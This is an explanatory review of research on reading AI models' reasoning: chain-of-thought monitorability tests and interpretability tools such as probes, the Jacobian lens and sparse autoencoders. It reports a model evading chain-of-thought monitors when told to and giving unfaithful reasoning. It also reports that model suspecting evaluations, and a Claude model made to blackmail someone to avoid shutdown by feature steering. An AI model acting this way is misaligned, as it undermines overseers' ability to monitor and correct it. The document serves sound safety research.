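The simplest test is to forbid the model to write any steps and see which problems it can still solve. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this with problems from mathematics competitions. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, Astra. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the second figure.

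OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, including tasks where it had to give a numerical answer immediately and couldn't work through the problem elsewhere in its output. OpenAI has no current plans to offer that setting to customers, but a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may also do so when reasoning is switched on. Its chain of thought might then not include the steps that led to the answer.

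Mathematics is only one area, and competition problems are unusually self-contained. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, covers 43 benchmarks in several domains. Redwood is concerned that monitors couldn't easily catch dangerous planning in models that reason extensively without text. Such models might also drift from human patterns of thought, because they would no longer have to express their reasoning in the kind of language they learned from people.

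Some models are designed to do more of their reasoning in vectors, which researchers call latent reasoning. Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to feed its final vector back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. The editing tests would miss much of what such a model does, because deleting or paraphrasing every written word could leave the vectors that carry the calculation untouched. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

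Astra reportedly takes a more limited step in that direction with recurrent depth, which repeats a block of layers before each token. The news site Forkast says this technique makes Astra's reasoning traces less legible than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style and uses more phrases with no clear meaning, although its reasoning was generally still possible to follow. It is less certain that recurrent depth is the cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is still investigating what does.

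### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model part of the record of what Astra did and asking it about Astra's behaviour. In some tests, OpenAI asks whether a change to the prompt, such as a planted hint, influenced Astra's answer. In others, it asks which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether Astra's work has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task.

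The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. OpenAI calls it g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

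When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not everywhere. On a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in much weaker models three years earlier. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A monitor that saw only outputs and actions did better on Astra overall, though a monitor with access to everything generally did worse.

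OpenAI also tests controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between capital and lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. The question required only recall, so Astra did not need to reason in the text.

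Earlier models could hardly shape their written reasoning even when asked, which was one reason to trust it. High controllability removes that reason, though it doesn't mean that a model misrepresents its reasoning in ordinary use. Astra sometimes got past monitors when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, especially monitors that read only the chain of thought. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules.

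Anthropic also examines this ability. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the more permissive version of Fable 5.2, covers chain-of-thought controllability as one of the model's evasive abilities, according to the outline followed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

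### Where outside tests run out

Testers can only check for influences they think to plant, such as a professor's opinion, a fake answer key or a reordered list of options. The chain of thought may mention every planted hint and still omit something else that affects the model's everyday answers.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counted these signs by reading the chain of thought, so the figure excludes any suspicion that Astra didn't write down. This is a problem for tests meant to find what the chain of thought leaves out.

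Even a clean result doesn't show which procedure the model used, as with the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2. Inserting a mistake in the shopping problem can't reveal facts about the model's activations, such as how it first got the 12 or whether it had already worked out the total before it began to write.

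## Reading which concepts are active inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for the 12 in the shopping problem, or for "Peru" in the Lima prompt, before the model has written anything. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that checks an activation for a single piece of information, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. A lens converts the activation into a ranked list of words, so it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

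### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents Peru while it works on the Lima prompt. They write a few hundred prompts, half of which imply Peru without naming it and half of which imply other countries. They run the model on each prompt, save the residual stream at one layer and one position (the last token, say), and label each saved vector "Peru" or "not Peru". Then they fit a linear classifier:

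$$P(\text{Peru} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction in the same space and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the formula gives values near 1 for the Peru vectors and near 0 for the others. A quicker method skips the fitting and sets $w$ to the average of the Peru vectors minus the average of the rest.

High accuracy on the training prompts means very little, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate a few hundred vectors perfectly even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new prompts, and these shouldn't repeat words that gave away the label in training. If every Peru prompt mentions Lima, the probe may have learned only to detect the word "Lima", and it will do just as well on any new prompt that mentions Lima. It would be better to train the probe on prompts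 about Machu Picchu and ceviche and test it on prompts about Lima.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic built probes this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Another useful check is to train a classifier on the words of the prompt alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model worked anything out.

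A probe that passes all these tests shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe learns whatever pattern separates the two groups of vectors, and the model's later layers may ignore that pattern completely, as with "Chicago" in Nanda's Michael Jordan example. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher still has to intervene along $w$. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the information may be at another layer or position, or in a form that no single direction captures.

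### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Lenses reuse the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which turns a model's final vector into a score for each token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied it to vectors from the middle of a model, a technique known as the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The function "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

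*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face explainer, tries this on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top words are bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens works less well in earlier layers because a model represents things differently at different depths. $W_U$ fits the final layer, so using it on an early one can produce gibberish. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which has a separate linear translation for each layer. They trained each translation to match the model's final prediction.

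That goal makes intermediate steps harder to see. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question that requires working out "Mars" to reach the answer, "red". They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list if it appeared at all. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

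Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It relies on measuring small effects. If someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$, all the numbers in the final vector shift a little. The Jacobian is the full table of those shifts, with one entry for each pair of numbers, or about 17 million entries for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The lens uses an average table for each layer:

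$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \sum_{s \le u} \frac{\partial z_{p,u}}{\partial h_{p,s}}$$

Here $h_{p,s}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ at position $s$ in passage $p$, where the change happens. The final vector at the same position or a later one, $u$, is $z_{p,u}$, and $N$ is the number of such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

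$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The averaging matters because a table from a single prompt would mix a concept's general effect on the output with effects specific to that prompt. In the Lima prompt, adding a little more Peru to the activation makes the model more likely to output "Peru" at some point. It also makes "sol" more likely, because later layers are about to look up Peru's currency. In other texts, the later layers would use Peru differently, for example to name its capital. Averaging over many passages should largely cancel out these context-dependent effects and leave the general tendency to output "Peru". The lens can then label the direction with the concept itself, however the model uses it in the current prompt.

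The table also includes effects on later tokens. Right after "Lima", a model is unlikely to write "Peru" as the next word, but it may well do so a few words later. Nanda, in his commentary in Dehaene and colleagues, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later effects, since versions limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens. He also explains why the Jacobian works better here than the tuned lens's regression. Regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the end, given its current state, and this includes everything the later layers will work out. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what is in the activation now.

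On the spider prompt in Gemma, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed the word at all. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known hidden step. The J-lens found that step most often on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The team considers that a strength, because the next token is often not the hidden step they want to find.

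### From 21 to 42 to 49

In Claude models, the J-lens gives mostly noise for the first third of the layers. Recognisable concepts appear from about layer 38 to layer 92, and in the last few layers the J-lens instead shows the token the model is about to write.

One experiment shows that the concepts active in the middle layers can differ from the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the next piece of the word. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

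They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer sum, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The usual way to do this has two intermediate results:

$$4 + 17 = 21, \qquad 21 \times 2 = 42, \qquad 42 + 7 = 49$$

At the last token of the prompt, the lens showed all three numbers in that order. None of them was at the top of the list in the early layers, and they began to climb together. Then 21 reached first place at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

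An intervention that didn't use the lens supported this. For each number, the team averaged the activations over many sums where that step had some other value, subtracted the average for sums with the true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Replacing the 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, but not at much earlier or later layers. Replacing the 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing the 49 worked only near the end. Nanda finds this agreement persuasive because the two methods find their directions in different ways. He adds that the paper samples only 25 layers, so the steps may overlap more than its graphs show.

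### Swapping a spider for an ant

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, and researchers can use those directions to edit an activation as well as read it. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and measure how much of each the activation contains:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

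$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts correctly even when the directions overlap. The vector $c$ holds the amounts of spider and ant, and $c_{\text{swapped}}$ holds them in reverse order. The part of the activation outside these two directions stays the same.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens. After the swap, the model answers 6.

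The team repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same type. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's top choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some replacements may have failed because the model goes straight from the first item to the answer, and others because the lens direction is a poor match for the one the model uses.

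In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept, such as spider for ant, took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer directly, so the model does seem to use the animal before it has the number of legs. Another possible explanation for the successful swaps is that the "spider" direction overlaps with "eight", so that swapping the animals indirectly swaps the answers. In that case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

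Swaps in the arithmetic example give even clearer evidence. When the team replaced the 42 in Sonnet 4.5 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced the 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. An overlap between 63 and one particular answer can't explain both results. The lens also showed the word "doubled" on the way to 42, and changing it to "tripled" also gave 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen somewhere the lens can't reach.

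A model can use some concepts to answer several different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that a single swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This is the test needed for the Lima prompt, but with different countries. The full results are more mixed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens's directions for them may not match the model's own.

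### A small share of the activation

There are more lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of them could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ask how much of an activation a few can rebuild. They define the J-space as the set of all vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the nearest such vector, and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the variance (a measure of how much activations differ from one another).

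The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain a person can report and reason with. The paper tests whether the J-space has a similar function and takes no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

The team tested whether the small J-space part matters more than its size suggests by splitting individual concepts in the same way and swapping one part at a time. They used two tasks. In the report task, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The team took each concept's direction from the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer". In the inference task, the model answered 90 two-step questions, and the team took the concept directions from the probes described above.

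| What the team swapped | Share of variance, report task | Success, report task | Share of variance, inference task | Success, inference task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | about 93% | 0% | 85–90% | 6% |

In the report task, the team scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, and counted a swap as a success if the new concept reached the model's top five choices. In the inference task, the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

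The last row tests whether a swap in the remainder acts indirectly, by causing later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space, where the model could then use it as normal. When the team prevented this by holding the lens coordinates at their original values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

The report result partly follows from how the lens works, since its directions come from measuring effects on what the model says. The inference result is more surprising. In one of these questions, the hidden concept is China, which the model never has to say, yet the part of the concept closest to the word "China" accounts for most of the effect.

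### What the model does without the readable part

The team also looked for tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then said French when asked what language the passage was in. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence into the text.

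Across eight passages, the correct language name, such as "Spanish", appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks. The model used the name to identify the language and to answer questions about it, but not to continue writing in that language. Someone reading only the lens could not have told which tasks used the name.

Sometimes the lens doesn't show information the model needs. To know where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, a model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. When Sonnet continued such a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties made no difference to the line breaks.

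When the team asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in the prompt. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from F to S, as in "sixty". The results were similar across eleven passages. The model evidently tracks line length all the time, but in a form the lens can read only when the task requires the model to report the number or use it in a further step.

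Probes can detect some of what the lens misses, and the two can disagree even when both are working properly. In another experiment, the team showed Sonnet some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, barely moved, though it responded strongly to real Python. The reverse happened with verb tense. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated the probe for tense, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

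Finally, the team deleted the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sonnet did about as well as before at classifying a text's sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. On a set of maths word problems, the deletion hurt performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

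The concepts a lens can read are therefore a small part of the computation, though an important part for multi-step reasoning. The model may still be using a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. The team calls tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", but acknowledges that it has no general way to predict which tasks those are.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 25 passages instead of 1,000; the original paper had shown that 25 were enough for a good lens. Nanda concludes that the paper's core claims replicate and that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results.

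The individual results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The team found clear effects when the hidden step was a word in another language or the correct spelling of a misspelt word. Swapping a concept only weakly changed what Qwen reported, and telling Qwen to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The arithmetic experiment and a test of planned rhymes failed. Nanda suspects that his team made a mistake or that Qwen is less capable than Claude.

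On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The model may therefore be skipping the intermediate step, an explanation the paper had ruled out for Claude. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capital cities and arrive at Paris without going through France. Swapping "France" would then work only because it overlaps with "Paris". Nanda thinks his questions were too easy, with too many closely related pairs like France and Paris.

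So the replication is stronger evidence for readable intermediate concepts than for the particular sequences in the arithmetic and spider examples. The best evidence for those sequences still comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a less favourable result. The logit lens predicted upcoming words better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the test didn't measure how well each lens predicted hidden steps. In Claude, too, the J-lens was the weakest at predicting the next token.

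The post shows that a lens can score well in an evaluation by listing the same common tokens every time. One altered version of the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of the 11 layers, until the author looked at its output. Over 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of the same nine tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

### Missing words and misleading ones

A lens can only name concepts that have a single token. Claude's vocabulary has no single token for "photosynthesis", so the J-lens shows "phot" at best, and "blackmail" appears as "black". The reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues have tried a version that learns a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including long ones. It found "photosynthesis", and swapping its Tchaikovsky direction for its Beethoven direction changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from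 Russian to German. But, like the tuned lens, this version sometimes shows the answer before the model has reached it.

A model's vocabulary also affects which concepts researchers notice. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found this token in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse. Weakening the concept made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, other models may have similar concepts that no lens has shown because their vocabularies have no single token for them.

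Even when every concept has a name, the lens doesn't show how they fit together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is working out how many legs a spider has, or from one that has just read about eight spiders. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those are noise or content they fail to recognise. They advise looking for groups of related words and giving more weight to an idea that appears in several layers or at several neighbouring positions.

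A word can also look significant when it isn't. Nanda expects many such false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people overinterpreting a list of words. He thinks the lens is good for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, for instance during a safety audit, but less useful for confirming them. He would like more data on how often it is misleading.

A reader commenting on the online version of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* used a J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. On control examples without the hidden behaviour, the detector scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. But chance on such a scale is normally 0.5, which is below the margin of error (0.532 to 0.659), so the test doesn't rule out false positives. On new examples of the real behaviour, the detector scored 0.746, while a simple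 method based on word frequencies in the text scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the standard the commenter had set beforehand for showing that the lens was better.

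## Splitting the internal activity into meaningful parts

The J-lens can describe in words at most about a tenth of the variance in an activation. To account for the rest, researchers try to split the whole activation into meaningful parts, but they disagree about what the parts should be.

### Neurons and directions

The obvious candidate is the neuron, which in a language model is one entry in the expanded vector inside an MLP. In most recent models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, puts one of them through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two. The result is a single number $a_j$, the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $w_j$, and the MLP adds up the products:

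$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

A neuron can therefore only move the residual stream along one line, in either direction. If every neuron had a reliable label, researchers could interpret an MLP's activity by looking up the labels of its most active neurons.

Early attempts to label neurons went badly because some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave this as a reason to think that neurons are the wrong unit for people trying to understand a network. The paper also described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

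The alternative to using single neurons is to use directions, which can run across many neurons at once. Probes and lenses already use directions, but a probe needs a chosen concept and a lens needs a vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds directions without either. Researchers call these directions features.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers look beyond individual neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues first formalised in 2022, according to the explainer *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. The hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few concepts are active at the same time.

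Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: Peru, spiders and jazz. It can space them evenly around a circle:

$$\phi_{\text{Peru}} = (1,\,0), \quad \phi_{\text{spider}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \phi_{\text{jazz}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Projecting an activation onto each direction gives these readings:

| Active concepts | Activation | Peru reading | Spider reading | Jazz reading |
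|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spider | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Peru and spider | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, it perfectly recovers a concept that occurs alone, recovers two at half strength when they occur together, and loses all three when they all occur together. But if each concept appears independently in 1% of tokens, two or more coincide in only about 1% of the tokens where any appears, so the network can represent a third concept with few of these errors.

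The individual neurons are much harder to read than the three directions, because each direction has one meaning and neither neuron does. The first neuron is at −0.5 for both spiders and jazz. The second is positive for spiders, negative for jazz and zero for Peru.

Larger networks have room for far more features. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the example. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post about Anthropic's work, describes a toy network that must represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

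### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them from the activations alone:

1. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activations from one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list is much longer than the activation, for example 65,536 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers.
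3. A decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths: $\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at one.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the saved activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total feature strength, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily it counts.

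The penalty is necessary because many combinations of concepts can rebuild the same activation. For example, one unit of Peru perfectly rebuilds the activation (1, 0) from the circle, but so does a mixture of 1.5 Peru, 0.5 spider and 0.5 jazz, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes toward the solution with one concept.

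The penalty also makes feature strengths come out slightly too low. A Peru strength of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. The total, 0.19, is lower than the 0.20 given by the true strength of 1. Many newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and allowing only a fixed number of features to be active.

This procedure assumes that each activation is a sum of a few items from a long list. It finds a list that makes this approximately true, without checking whether the items are meaningful.

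### Putting labels on features

The features of a trained autoencoder are numbered but have no labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the snippets of text that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They also apply the logit lens to the feature's direction to see which words it promotes. A language model can do both jobs when there are too many features for people to examine.

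Labels made this way can miss differences that matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, and both promote words for green. Suppressing one of them changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature is about green as a numerical colour code. When the question asks for the code, suppressing that feature changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

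The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. It reconstructs the outputs of the MLPs. Anthropic's researchers told the features apart by looking at the later features each one connects to. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that would change the answer to a given prompt. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the text that activated each feature. It scored 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

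The usual label describes when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does. This difference could matter in a safety investigation. The same researchers examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of these features made Haiku blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. Its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others were about discussing it.

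### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is never exact, and the difference between it and $h$ has no labels. Researchers can measure how much this difference matters by replacing the real activation with the reconstruction and letting the model continue. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a complete explanation of $\hat{h}$ would therefore have explained a noticeably worse model than GPT-4.

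The list of features an autoencoder finds isn't unique. If a researcher trains a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a feature for currencies may split into separate ones for the sol, the yen and currency symbols in computer code. Both lists may be accurate at their own level of detail, and the loss doesn't show which level the model uses.

Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes a feature's label wrong in particular cases. Suppose a text about Peru activates two directions at right angles, "Peru" and "South American country", each with strength 1. Using two separate features incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing diagonally between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a Peru feature that already includes "South American country", and a feature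 for South American countries that does not activate on Peru. Someone using the second feature to find texts about South America would miss the Peruvian ones, and could not tell this from the snippets used to label the feature.

### Disappointing results in use

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders, despite such flaws, were good enough for the practical job of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so to work better on jailbreaks it hadn't seen.

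A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions lost some of the relevant information.

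The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but kept autoencoders as a tool, finding them fairly helpful for spotting problems in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is less positive even about that use, because simple methods could also find the dataset problems. In its tests across many datasets, SAE probes sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

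These experiments are strong evidence against using autoencoders where labelled examples already exist. They provide less evidence about using autoencoders to explore a model without knowing what to look for. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that a future version will be useful, but criticizes most earlier studies for judging autoencoders by indirect measures such as reconstruction quality instead of comparing them with simple alternatives. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and ask whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

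Anthropic still uses autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour, but has found the volume of output to be a problem. A short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and the June edition of *Circuits Updates* calls many features "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. Researchers in the company's fellows programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged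 features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

While autoencoders were losing favour, some researchers went back to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it.

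His main estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so that last group would contain about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

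Older studies had found almost no interpretable neurons. The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

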